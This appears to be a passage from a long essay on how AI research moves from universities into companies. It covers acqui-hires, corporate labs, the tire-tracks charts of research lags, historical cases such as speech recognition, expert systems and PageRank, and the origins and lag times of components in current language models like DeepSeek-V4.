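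Microsoft set the pattern in March 2024, when it hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot startup, and paid the company about $650 million, mostly for a licence. Britain's competition authority decided it could review the hiring as a merger, then cleared it. That August, Google paid about $2.7 billion for a licence from Character.AI and rehired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google to start the company.

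Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor, founded the robotics company Covariant with former students in 2017. In August 2024, Amazon hired Abbeel, two other founders and about a quarter of its staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to Covariant's robot models.

These deals give investors a chance to recover their money even if the startup never sells a product, because the team is valuable. That should make investors a little more willing to fund distant goals. But the startup's original research often ends when the deal goes through. Inflection turned from its own chatbot to selling AI services to businesses, and Character.AI said it would rely more on models that other companies had built. The people who left may continue the same research at the large firm, but it then has to compete with the firm's other projects for staff and computing power.

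### Company labs that once had long horizons

Several company labs had no funding rounds to prepare for and did long-term research for years, but narrowed it when their parent companies' circumstances or priorities changed.

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American telephone service until the government broke it up in 1984. Regulators let AT&T cover much of the cost of research through telephone charges, so the company could wait for results. Scientists at the lab invented the transistor in 1947. After the breakup, the lab eventually passed to a telephone equipment company that faced strong competition. In 2008 its owner, Alcatel-Lucent, withdrew from basic physics research, saying it wanted to focus on areas closer to its business, such as networks, wireless and software.

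Google DeepMind began work on AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, in 2016. By 2020 AlphaFold's predictions were nearly as accurate as laboratory experiments for many proteins. Four years is a little short of long-horizon work as defined here, but the outcome was very uncertain and no product supported the project. Google could afford to wait. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off another £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

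The commercial race changed DeepMind's position. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would speed up progress in AI. The press reported in July 2026 that Google DeepMind had moved most of the AlphaFold team to other work.

A company can reassign a team that has reached its goal and still support long-horizon research. AlphaFold had solved most of its original problem, and Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company founded in 2021, uses the technology to develop drugs. A better test of Google's support is whether it will start another project as speculative as AlphaFold was in 2016, be as patient with it, and give it a fair share of its computers. The reported reassignment makes that look less likely, but the reports concern only one team.

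Meta's research lab, FAIR, opened in 2013 under LeCun and published most of its work. For years its researchers had a good deal of freedom to choose long-term problems. In early 2023 Meta set up a separate group to build generative AI products. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company was bringing the two groups closer together to work towards general intelligence and put the results into products.

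In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and would give each person more responsibility. LeCun, who had been at Meta for about 12 years, left soon afterwards. He said that some uses of his new company's research would overlap with Meta's business, but many would not. By their own accounts, Meta wanted quicker decisions about products, and LeCun wanted to work on a method that Meta was not building its products around.

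Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside neural networks, and until recently it aimed to explain them completely. On December 3, 2026, it shifted its focus to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team made the change because a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are progressing well. Anthropic already builds monitors on such tools, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against dangerous behaviour.

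Eighteen months is about the length of a startup's funding round, but the team attributes its choice to which methods are working and does not mention money. Commercial pressure may still have played some part, since monitors are useful to a company that sells models. The choice looks sensible if far more capable models will arrive within a few years, because a full explanation that came after them would be too late to help. If progress is slower, the team will have turned away from the harder question too soon.

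## Ideas that left universities before 2013

Eighteen months is a short wait in computing research. The usual estimate is that a new idea takes 10 to 15 years to become a successful product. That estimate comes from the National Research Council's *Evolving the High Performance Computing and Communications Initiative* (1995). The Council advised the US government on science, and the report's committee wanted the government to keep funding computing research at universities.

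### The tire-tracks charts

The committee charted about a dozen technologies, with bars showing when universities and companies were researching each one and when companies were selling it. Arrows mark ideas and people moving between them. The bars look like tyre marks, so people call the chart and its successors "tire tracks". The committee concluded that a major idea takes "at least 10 years, more often 15" to get from the first research to commercial success.

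Every technology on the chart linking research to industry had already succeeded commercially. Elizabeth Mynatt, who co-chaired the 2020 update, said in *Federal Funding Supports the Flow of Innovation*, in Communications of the ACM, that the chart was originally meant to give clear examples of new consumer technology that rested on decades of research. Many in Congress believed that Silicon Valley did not need public money. The National Research Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) calls its examples "illustrative rather than exhaustive". The chart in the council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012) links each research area to industries that mostly earn more than $1 billion a year. Mynatt's committee traced more than 800 examples, but the National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) notes that committees before 2012 kept no record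 of the evidence behind theirs.

Suppose a government funds 100 projects. Eight become industries after 15 years, two will do so after 40, and 90 never will. A committee that charts the successes after 20 years finds eight, each with a lag of 15 years. An official who reads the chart might expect a new project to become an industry in 15 years, when the chance of that is 8%. The chart also leaves out the two slowest successes, so it shows an average lag of 15 years instead of 20.

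The starting dates also depend on judgement. Mark Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, pointed out in 2016 that a new version of the chart had moved the start of the research behind microprocessors back to 1965, six years before the microprocessor's invention. This lengthened the lag between research and sales without changing any sales dates. Hill also asked whether the United States would have led these industries without the funded research, a question that a chart of successes cannot answer.

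The 2003 committee observed that industry alone did not do the necessary research in any of its examples, but it had set out to chart government-sponsored work. Its more interesting examples began in companies. IBM pioneered relational databases, which store information in linked tables, but did not sell them at first. Researchers at Berkeley, with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), developed the idea until startups could sell it, and IBM followed.

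Hill's list of the categories in the 1995 chart includes graphics, networking and parallel computing, but nothing from AI. Yet the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had by then supported AI for three decades. Evidence of AI's record before 2013 therefore has to come from individual cases, including one that went badly.

### Speech recognition

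In 1971 Lawrence Roberts of DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to build a computer that could understand continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Roberts wanted a system that could recognize 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers reduced the goal to 1,000 words, a few speakers, a quiet room and a restricted subject. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes the program in detail.

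Most DARPA-funded groups tried to give the computer knowledge about the speaker, the topic and the rules of English. James and Janet Baker used statistics alone. They were graduate students who had moved from Rockefeller University to Carnegie Mellon because Rockefeller had neither speech experts nor enough computing power. James Baker had learned the mathematics at a defence research institute, according to Speech Technology, and applied it to speech in 1972.

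The method, the hidden Markov model, treats speech as a chain of sounds that the computer cannot observe directly. It can observe only the recording that the sounds produce. Given a recording Y, the program looks for the words W that make this product largest:

P(Y | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that recording. The second is the probability that people say those words in that order. "Pear" and "pair" fit a recording equally well, so the choice depends on the second term, which is higher for "a ripe pear" than for "a ripe pair."

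The model also rests on the assumption that each sound depends only on the one just before it, which makes the search manageable. Suppose a recording has 100 moments and there are 50 possible sounds at each. That gives 50 to the 100th power possible chains, far too many to check. Because of the assumption, the program needs to keep only the best chain ending in each sound. At the next moment, it tries extending each of those 50 chains with each of the 50 possible sounds. This takes about 250,000 steps in all.

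By the end of the five years, HARPY, a Carnegie Mellon program that grew out of the Bakers' DRAGON, had come closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had agreed beforehand on how to test the systems. Some researchers and DARPA managers thought the programme had failed, and DARPA cancelled the planned second five years.

Companies funded continued work on the method. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM had developed it independently, and the Bakers joined IBM in 1975. Their program there had a 1,000-word vocabulary and took about an hour to process one sentence. They left in 1979 because they thought IBM was too slow to sell simpler products, though companies are more often criticized for neglecting long-term research. After working at an Exxon subsidiary, they founded Dragon Systems in 1982.

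In its early years Dragon earned its money from custom projects, government contracts and products that required users to pause between words. DARPA had returned to speech research in 1984, and it gave Dragon the first of several contracts in 1986. Late in 1993 the Bakers realised that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for continuous speech. To pay for the extra staff they needed, Dragon sold a quarter of its stock to Seagate, a maker of disk drives. In 1997, 25 years after Baker first applied the method to speech, Dragon released NaturallySpeaking, which took continuous dictation and had a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM brought out a competitor within weeks.

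DARPA's second programme tested every group's system on the same material each year. Good methods spread quickly to all the groups and into products, though critics thought the tests also reduced the variety of approaches. The inventors sold their company, Dragon, in 2000 for shares in a Belgian company that collapsed in an accounting scandal soon afterwards.

### Expert systems

An expert system applies rules that its builders have collected from specialists. The first, DENDRAL, began at Stanford in 1965 as a project to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Its leaders were the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan, who had just finished a doctorate in philosophy. NASA funded it at first, hoping to analyse chemicals on other planets, and DARPA joined later. After almost ten years, DENDRAL could match expert chemists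 on certain kinds of molecule.

Its successor, MYCIN, which the Stanford group developed between 1972 and 1980, helped doctors diagnose blood infections. Its rules had the form "if the bacteria have this shape and the patient has this condition, there is evidence of strength 0.6 for this organism". If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, MYCIN combined them as a + b(1 − a), so strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. The group kept the rules separate from the program that applied them, so a company could, in principle, use the same program with rules about its own business.

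Expert systems looked like a product, and professors founded companies to sell them. Edward Feigenbaum and Stanford colleagues started IntelliGenetics (later IntelliCorp) in 1980 and Teknowledge in 1981, and Carnegie Mellon researchers started Carnegie Group in 1983. Two firms from MIT's AI laboratory, Symbolics and Lisp Machines, built computers specially for LISP, the programming language most AI researchers used.

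The best-known success among expert systems was XCON, which John McDermott's team at Carnegie Mellon built for Digital Equipment Corporation to check that customers' computer orders had the right parts. But by the late 1980s XCON had more than 6,000 rules, and staff had to change about half of them every year as the products changed. John McCarthy, who created LISP, called expert systems "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless. In 1985 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment said that only fundamental breakthroughs would overcome their weaknesses. A startup with a year or two of funding was poorly placed to make such breakthroughs.

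Cheap general-purpose computers caught up with specialized LISP machines in about 1987. The manufacturer Lisp Machines went bankrupt that year and Symbolics in 1993, and Teknowledge merged with another firm. Some of the technology survived, and the National Research Council cited an estimate of more than 12,000 expert systems in use in the late 1990s and a North American market of about $250 million. The council blamed the field's troubles as much on inflated expectations as on the technology, and thought the name "expert system" was part of the problem.

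The first of these companies opened 15 years after DENDRAL began, so the idea reached the market with the usual delay, and it still disappointed most of its buyers. A less visible result of the same research lasted longer. LISP, which dates from 1958, introduced a way for the computer to automatically recover memory that a program had finished using. Java, released in 1995 and soon one of the most widely used programming languages, manages memory the same way.

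### PageRank

In 1994 NSF, DARPA and NASA began a joint programme on digital libraries. One award went to a Stanford project that aimed to give people a single way to search many online collections. Larry Page, a graduate student on the project, wondered whether the links between web pages could show which pages mattered. Sergey Brin, another student, joined him, supported by an NSF fellowship. Their work led to Google, though nobody had planned a search company. The 2003 committee mentions Google as an example of what came out of federal funding.

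PageRank scores a page by the scores of the pages that link to it. Each page divides its own score equally among the pages it links to. For a web of N pages, the score of page A is:

score(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × (the sum of the shares that A receives)

Page and Brin usually set d at 0.85. A page's score is then the share of time someone would spend on it if they clicked a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page.

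In a web of three pages, A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. The scores are 0.39 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.40 for C. A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores higher because its link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, which links to nothing else. Scoring the whole web means solving an enormous set of equations. The scores form an eigenvector, a concept mathematicians understood long before the web existed. Earlier search engines relied mostly on the words in a page, which its owner could stuff with popular search terms.

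Page began collecting links in 1996. Stanford applied for a patent, and when the students could not agree a deal with existing search companies, they founded Google in September 1998 and took a licence. Stanford accepted shares as part of the payment and sold them for about $336 million in 2005. Google followed the traditional route of a federal grant, a university patent and a startup, which took about two years. Very few university patents earn nearly as much, so the case is weak evidence of what a technology transfer office can usually expect.

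### Neural networks

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, multiplying them by adjustable numbers called weights. Backpropagation calculates how to change each weight to reduce the network's error. In a chain with only two weights, 2 and 3, an input of 1 produces an output of 6. If the right answer is 5 and the error is half the squared difference, then by the chain rule of calculus the error grows at a rate of 3 with the first weight and 2 with the second. Lowering each weight by a hundredth of its rate gives 1.97 and 2.98, and the output falls to 5.87.

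The calculation for one layer reuses the results for the layer after it, so finding all the rates in a network with a million weights takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. Nudging the weights one by one would take a million runs.

Several people had worked out backpropagation by the 1970s. David Rumelhart (University of California, San Diego), Geoffrey Hinton (then at Carnegie Mellon) and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986 by showing that networks trained with it learned useful features without having them specified by hand. The US Office of Naval Research and a private foundation paid for the work. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked taking military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which combines federal and provincial funds with private donations, supported him there and freed him from most teaching.

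Interest in neural networks faded in the 1990s. Computers were slow, datasets were small, and deep networks were hard to train. The standard sigmoid unit shrank the error signal to at most a quarter of its size as it passed backward through each layer, so unless the weights were large, less than a millionth of the signal reached the first of ten layers. Other methods worked as well on small problems and had better theory, and reviewers at the main conferences grew impatient with neural networks.

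In 2004, after its first AI programme had ended, CIFAR started another, on neural computation, with Hinton as director. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yann LeCun. The budget was small, and much of it went on meetings, students and researchers' time. CIFAR chose people and renewed the programme for several years at a time, without asking for a particular product. In 2006 Hinton's group showed how to train deep networks one layer at a time, which revived interest in them. Researchers later found that with enough data and better units they could skip the layer-by-layer training.

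Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland also kept working on neural networks, and its networks won image-recognition contests in 2011. The result would probably have come without CIFAR, though CIFAR probably made it happen sooner and made Canada its centre.

The first commercial gains were in speech. In 2009 Hinton's students Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl used a deep network to recognise the basic sounds in recordings. The network replaced the part of the system that scored how well each sound fitted the recording, but the system still used a hidden Markov model like the Bakers'. Students from the group then spent time at Microsoft, IBM and Google, which had far more recorded speech than the group did.

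In 2012 researchers from Toronto and the three companies published their results together. The deep network got 18.5% of words wrong on a standard test of telephone conversations, compared with 27.4% for the older method, when both were trained on 309 hours of speech. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to match that. Google put a deep network into its Android phones the same year. The companies had little reason to hide the method from each other, since the idea was already public and their advantage lay in their data.

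The second result came in October 2012, from a contest based on ImageNet, Fei-Fei Li's collection of labelled photos. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network later called AlexNet. Each program could make five guesses at what a photo showed. AlexNet missed the right answer on 15.3% of photos, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The network had about 60 million weights, and Krizhevsky trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Universities produced the network and the labelled photos, Nvidia made the cards, and the design built on an earlier one from Bell Labs.

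Hinton and the two students then formed a three-person company with no product. They auctioned it by email during an AI conference that December, and Baidu, Microsoft, DeepMind and Google bid. Google won with a bid of $44 million and completed the purchase in March 2013. Akcigit and colleagues treat the sale as an early sign that AI research was moving from universities to companies with large amounts of compute. They also note that the steep rise in top industry pay coincided with the advances in image recognition that AlexNet set off.

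### What Bell Labs invented

Some of the most useful machine learning of this period began in a company. LeCun joined AT&T's Bell Labs in 1988, after a year with Hinton in Toronto, and applied backpropagation to handwritten postcodes. He used a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights across the whole image to detect a pattern wherever it appears. Connecting every pixel of a 28 by 28 image to every unit of an equally large layer takes 614,656 weights, while a 5 by 5 grid needs 25. Kunihiko Fukushima had built a similar network around 1980 at the laboratories of Japan's public broadcaster, though he trained it differently.

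AT&T had a use for LeCun's network because it owned NCR, a maker of bank machines. From 1996, NCR sold a cheque reader based on the network, and by the end of the decade the reader was handling perhaps a tenth or more of American cheques. The 2003 committee observed that dominant firms like AT&T can profit from almost any advance in their field, much like Nelson's broad firms.

Support vector machines also came from Bell Labs. Vladimir Vapnik began developing the underlying theory at a state institute in Moscow in the 1960s and joined the lab around 1990. He and his colleagues published the method in 1992. It separates two groups of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side, so only the examples nearest the boundary affect its position. The method worked well on small datasets, spread to universities through published papers, and was a major reason researchers there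 lost interest in neural networks.

In 1995 Vapnik bet his department head, Larry Jackel, a dinner that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would still use neural networks like those of 1995. Banks were still using LeCun's neural-network cheque reader in 2005. Vapnik and Jackel both knew the subject well and worked in the same department, but they disagreed completely about which line of work had a future.

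AT&T split up in 1996. NCR got the cheque reader, while the researchers who had built it were divided between AT&T and a new company, Lucent. NCR also got the patent on convolutional networks, so LeCun could no longer freely develop his own method. AT&T later cut its research drastically. LeCun joined New York University in 2003, and much of the later work on convolutional networks took place in universities.

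### Measuring the lag in these cases

The lag in each case depends heavily on which piece of work one counts as the start.

| Idea in commercial use | Earliest root | Start of the version that people used | First major use | Lag from the root | Lag from the version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous dictation | 1966, mathematics of hidden Markov models | 1972, Baker's speech work | 1997 | 31 years | 25 years |
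| Expert systems | 1965, DENDRAL | 1972, MYCIN | 1980, XCON | 15 years | 8 years |
| PageRank | 1976, ranking journals by weighted citations | 1996, Page's link collection | 1998 | 22 years | 2 years |
| Deep networks for speech | 1986, backpropagation | 2009, Toronto's sound recogniser | 2012 | 26 years | 3 years |
| Cheque reading | 1980, Fukushima's network | 1989, LeCun's postcode reader | 1996 | 16 years | 7 years |

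The median is 22 years counted from the root and seven years counted from the later version. The tire-tracks charts show 10 to 15 years, which is between the two. These are famous cases, so they overstate how often research succeeds, as the charts do.

The second set of lags is better evidence of how long a researcher has to wait. Page waited two years and the Toronto students three. Other people had done most of the earlier work, and they got papers from it but no product. A funder who wants another PageRank has to support people who will never see the eventual product, and few of those people could have predicted it.

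### "Eating our seed corn"

Computer scientists raised an alarm much like today's around 1980, while the expert-system companies were forming. They warned that companies were hiring the people who would have trained the next generation, and compared those people to seed corn, the grain a farmer keeps for planting.

The first warning was *Rejuvenating experimental computer science* (1979), known as the Feldman report after one of its editors, Jerome Feldman. It grew out of a workshop for NSF. The workshop's organisers had asked every US computer science department that granted doctorates for comments. The report was about research that requires building and testing real computer systems. Universities could not afford the equipment, and the people who wanted to do this research were leaving for company laboratories.

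In July 1980, 56 heads or representatives of the 83 doctoral departments in the United States and Canada met at Snowbird, Utah, and all endorsed a second report. Peter Denning, then president of the ACM, a society for computer scientists, described the meeting in *Eating Our Seed Corn* (1981), a letter that accompanied the report.

Eric Roberts, a computer scientist who ran a department at the time, gives the figures in Stanford's *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?*. Universities produced 248 computer science PhDs in 1979. Fewer than 100 chose academic careers, though more than 650 academic posts were open. The number of professors with doctorates had risen by only 32 in four years, to 837, while student demand grew by 15% to 20% a year. The department heads feared that universities would lose the ability both to do basic research and to train researchers.

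The ratio of almost seven posts to each new academic probably exaggerated the problem for research. According to preliminary figures in Denning's letter, 53 doctoral departments filled an average of 2.5 of their 3.6 open posts. Colleges without doctoral programmes presumably had the worst shortages, because they had less to offer. Wellesley College, where Roberts worked, made six offers in one year before anyone accepted.

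Help came quickly from NSF and companies. By October 1980, NSF had new programmes for experimental research and young researchers, and companies were giving selected departments small grants and equipment discounts, according to Denning's *What is experimental computer science*. NSF's Coordinated Experimental Research programme, which grew out of concern to keep good professors (Aspray, 1990, *An Interview with W. Richards Adrion*), paid for equipment in more departments. NSF also spent nearly $5 million over five years on a network linking computer science researchers, an unusually large award for a division with $25 million a year, as *The computer science research network CSNET* explains. Some companies paid for PhD students who agreed to pursue academic careers, and companies also held back from hiring people away from departments, according to the Computing Research Association (CRA).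 Universities created new posts, and by 1990 the number of new PhDs had quadrupled to about 1,000 a year.

Much of the harm fell on undergraduates. Kent Curtis of NSF surveyed departments in 1982 and found that 80% had raised teaching loads, which made faculty jobs even less attractive. In the summer of 1984, nearly 400 professors of other subjects took courses to learn to teach computing, some for as little as two weeks. From around that year, departments turned students away. Berkeley admitted only students with perfect grades to its main computing degree.

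The historian William Aspray wrote in *The 1980s All Over Again?* (1997) that the problem was "resolved-or perhaps weathered", partly because young people lost some of their excitement about personal computers. Roberts argues instead that demand stayed high and departments shut students out, which gave the subject a reputation for being unwelcoming. Computing degrees eventually fell 42% below their peak. The limits on admission at Berkeley and Wellesley support Roberts's account, though lost enthusiasm may have played a part elsewhere.

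University research survived the crisis of 1980 and went on to produce PageRank and the revival of backpropagation in the 1980s and 1990s. Rescuing departments was easier then than it would be now, because a department could buy equipment close to what a company laboratory had. Under 40% of new PhDs chose academic jobs in 1979, compared with 33% of new AI PhDs in 2024, so their choices look similar. But unfilled academic posts made 1980 a crisis, and the share of PhDs who join companies does not measure those.

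The CRA feared another round of departures in the late 1990s. It reported that university research had become much more short-term, and so more like industry research, which removed one reason for professors and students to stay.

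## Where the ideas in today's AI systems came from

Most of the methods in a current language model are less than 13 years old, so researchers developed them while companies were hiring more and more people from universities. Some developers publish long technical reports that credit earlier work, which lets readers trace each method to the people who first proposed it.

DeepSeek-V4 is a convenient model to trace because its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, lets anyone download the weights and describes the design at length in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company estimated that the model was three to six months behind the best closed models when it came out. Larger open models have followed, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to Kimi (2026), but open models have a lot in common. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) found that 39 of the 48 language-model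 designs added to Hugging Face's widely used software library in 2025 take at least two of their three core blocks of code from another model, most often Meta's Llama. Part of the overlap comes from a change in how the library's programmers write code.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) is a useful comparison because it describes models built by a university. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released six of them in November 2026, along with their training data and code. They are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

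### Nine components and how long they took

DeepSeek's researchers used six of the nine methods in the table to build DeepSeek-V4: attention, the transformer, mixture of experts, AdamW, Muon and GRPO. They also cite a descendant of FlashAttention, and they replaced the usual form of learning from human feedback with a variant. They did not use direct preference optimisation (DPO), but the K2-Horizon team used a related method to stop its small models from repeating themselves in loops.

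| Component | What it does | First statement | First major product | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Lets a model draw on the most relevant words of a text | Université de Montréal, September 2014 | Google Translate, September 2016 | 2 years |
| Transformer | Builds a network around attention, so that it can process many words at once | Google, June 2017 | Google Search, October 2019 | 2 years 4 months |
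| Sparse mixture of experts | Uses only a small part of a large network for each word | Google, January 2017 | Mistral's Mixtral, December 2023 | 6 years 11 months |
| AdamW | Adjusts the weights during training | University of Freiburg, November 2017 | Google Search, October 2019 | 1 year 11 months |
| Learning from human feedback | Trains a model towards answers that people prefer | OpenAI and DeepMind, June 2017 | OpenAI's InstructGPT, January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
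| FlashAttention | Computes attention faster and in less memory | Stanford and Buffalo, May 2022 | PyTorch 2.0, March 2023 | 10 months |
| DPO | Learns from preferences without a separate reward model | Stanford, May 2023 | Mistral's Mixtral Instruct, December 2023 | 7 months |
| GRPO | Reinforces answers that beat the model's own average | DeepSeek, February 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 11 months |
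| Muon | Adjusts the weights in fewer training steps | An independent researcher with MIT and others, December 2024 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 months |

The product dates involve some judgement, because companies seldom announce which techniques a product uses. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, reportedly used a mixture of experts nine months before Mixtral did.

The median lag is just under two years. For the older cases, from continuous dictation to cheque reading, it was seven years, even when counted from the version that people used. All four methods from 2022 or later took less than a year. Transfer has probably become faster, since researchers now post papers and code the day they finish, but the table exaggerates the change because, like the tire-tracks charts, it leaves out slow methods that have not yet reached a product.

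### Attention and the transformer

Before 2014, a typical neural network for translation first squeezed the whole sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length, which worked badly for long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, a student visiting Montréal from a university in Bremen, worked with Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio on a network that could look back at every word of the original. For each word it writes, the network gives each original word a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

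weight of a word = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all the words)

To translate "the red car" into French, the network has to write "voiture" second, although "car" comes third in the English. If it scores "the" 0, "red" 1 and "car" 3, the weights are about 4%, 11% and 84%, so "voiture" depends mostly on "car".

Google's researchers were not far behind, as they published a translation network without attention the same month. Google added attention to Google Translate two years later. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), which compares academic and industry papers, also dates the shift to around 2014, when neural methods that academics had proposed began to replace the older statistical ones.

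The networks of 2014 still processed text one word at a time, and each step depended on the result of the one before. In 2017 a team at Google kept the attention mechanism but removed the word-by-word processing. Graphics chips could then handle all the words of a training text at once, which made it practical to train on far more text.

Attention takes a lot of computation because the model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) against every earlier one. A text of a million tokens has about 500 billion such pairs, which the model has to process in every layer. Much of DeepSeek's own contribution to DeepSeek-V4 reduces this computation. In some layers of the larger version, the model merges every four tokens into one entry and uses only the 1,024 most relevant entries. In others it merges every 128 tokens, so a million tokens become about 7,800 entries. At a million tokens, the larger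 version needs 27% of its predecessor's computation for each new token.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each advance reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given quality. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an earlier type of network, and extrapolated the results to the size of 2023 models. Together, the methods they examined made training about 3,360 times more efficient. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data for a factor of 3.7, and the other methods combined for a factor of about 2.6.

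By this measure, one Google paper matters far more than anything from a university. But the transformers in the comparison had at most 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 rests on a very long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an older paper, estimated the transformer's gain at 3 to 46 times. The LSTMs in the comparison also had no attention, so Montréal's contribution counts as part of Google's. And the measure covers only the first stage of training, so it leaves out the later work that makes a model helpful or good at reasoning.

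### Mixture of experts

Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan at MIT and Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton at Toronto proposed mixtures of experts in 1991. Several small networks specialise in different inputs, and another network determines how much each contributes to the output. A 2017 Google paper, which Hinton also co-wrote, made the method sparse by running only a few of the experts for each token. In the larger version of DeepSeek-V4, nearly every token goes to 6 of 384 experts in each layer, plus one that all tokens share. The model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights, or 3%, at a time.

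Using all the weights of a small model takes little compute, so the idea had little commercial value until companies built very large models 32 years later.

DeepSeek's researchers credit their own 2024 refinement, while the K2-Horizon team credits the 2017 paper and two later ones. A reader who stopped at either team's citations would credit companies and miss the earlier work at MIT and Toronto. The K2-Horizon team has since extended the idea to part of the attention calculation. Its 36-billion-weight model uses this method and, with about a seventh of its weights active, nearly matches a conventional model with 32 billion.

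### Learning from judgements and rewards

In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin trained a program to play Tetris by having a person watch and signal approval or disapproval. Groups in France and Germany then tried training programs on comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score each one. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind combined this approach with deep networks and used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

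The usual method trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number, so that answers people prefer get higher numbers. The link between the numbers and people's choices comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have rewards a and b, then:

probability that people prefer the first = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, people should prefer the first 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

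The Stanford group behind DPO showed that the reward model is unnecessary. When a model has trained as well as it can on a set of rewards, one can calculate each answer's reward from how much training raised or lowered its probability. The language model can therefore be trained directly on the comparisons. Suppose training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another. With the method's one adjustable setting at 1, the implied chance that people prefer the first answer is 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 80%, up from 50% before training.

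DeepSeek's researchers also dropped the separate reward model. For tasks with no clear right answer, they write scoring guides and have the language model itself judge the answers, which takes only a small number of human annotations.

Reasoning models learn mostly from problems with answers that a program can check. The basic method is to raise the probability of whatever led to a reward. Ronald Williams, who had helped make backpropagation famous, published it from Northeastern University in 1992. In 2022 researchers at Stanford and Google trained a language model on its own written reasoning, keeping the attempts that reached the right answer.

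GRPO, a training method DeepSeek published in 2024, compares a model's answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

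### Faster arithmetic

Tri Dao and Dan Fu were students at Stanford when they developed FlashAttention with three professors. An attention layer runs many calculations in parallel, and for a text of 8,000 tokens each one can produce 64 million scores. Existing programs wrote all the scores to the graphics chip's main memory and read them back, which could take longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention divides the scores into blocks that fit in the small, fast memory beside the processors, finishes each block there and keeps only the running totals. The results are the same apart from rounding, so a company could adopt it without retraining its models.

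Muon came from outside both universities and large companies. Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, developed it while competing to train a small language model as fast as possible. Jordan and six others, two of them at MIT, described it in a blog post that researchers still cite, including in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026).

Each training step produces a table of suggested changes to the weights, and a few strong patterns usually dominate it. Muon brings all the patterns to about the same strength by repeatedly replacing each strength s with:

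3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

The formula raises a pattern of strength 0.1 to 0.34 and then to 0.99. Further rounds move it above and below 1, so DeepSeek's engineers run the formula eight times and finish with two rounds of a gentler one, which takes 0.7 to 0.97 and then to 1.00. Moonshot's researchers had already trained a trillion-weight model on 15.5 trillion tokens with a modified Muon, as they report in *Kimi K2* (2025). The K2-Horizon team, at a university, stayed with AdamW.

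DeepSeek's version of Muon also includes a technique that the Soviet mathematician Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. Another part of the model keeps signals from growing out of control as they pass between layers by using a 1967 procedure that rescales a table of numbers until every row and column adds up to 1. Neither was research on AI, so no AI funder would have counted either as long-horizon work in the field.

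### Diffusion models

The best example of a long wait in recent AI comes from image generation. A diffusion model learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise. During training, a program mixes random noise into real pictures, from almost none to so much that nothing of the picture remains, and a network tries to guess what noise the program added. For a single pixel:

noisy value = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

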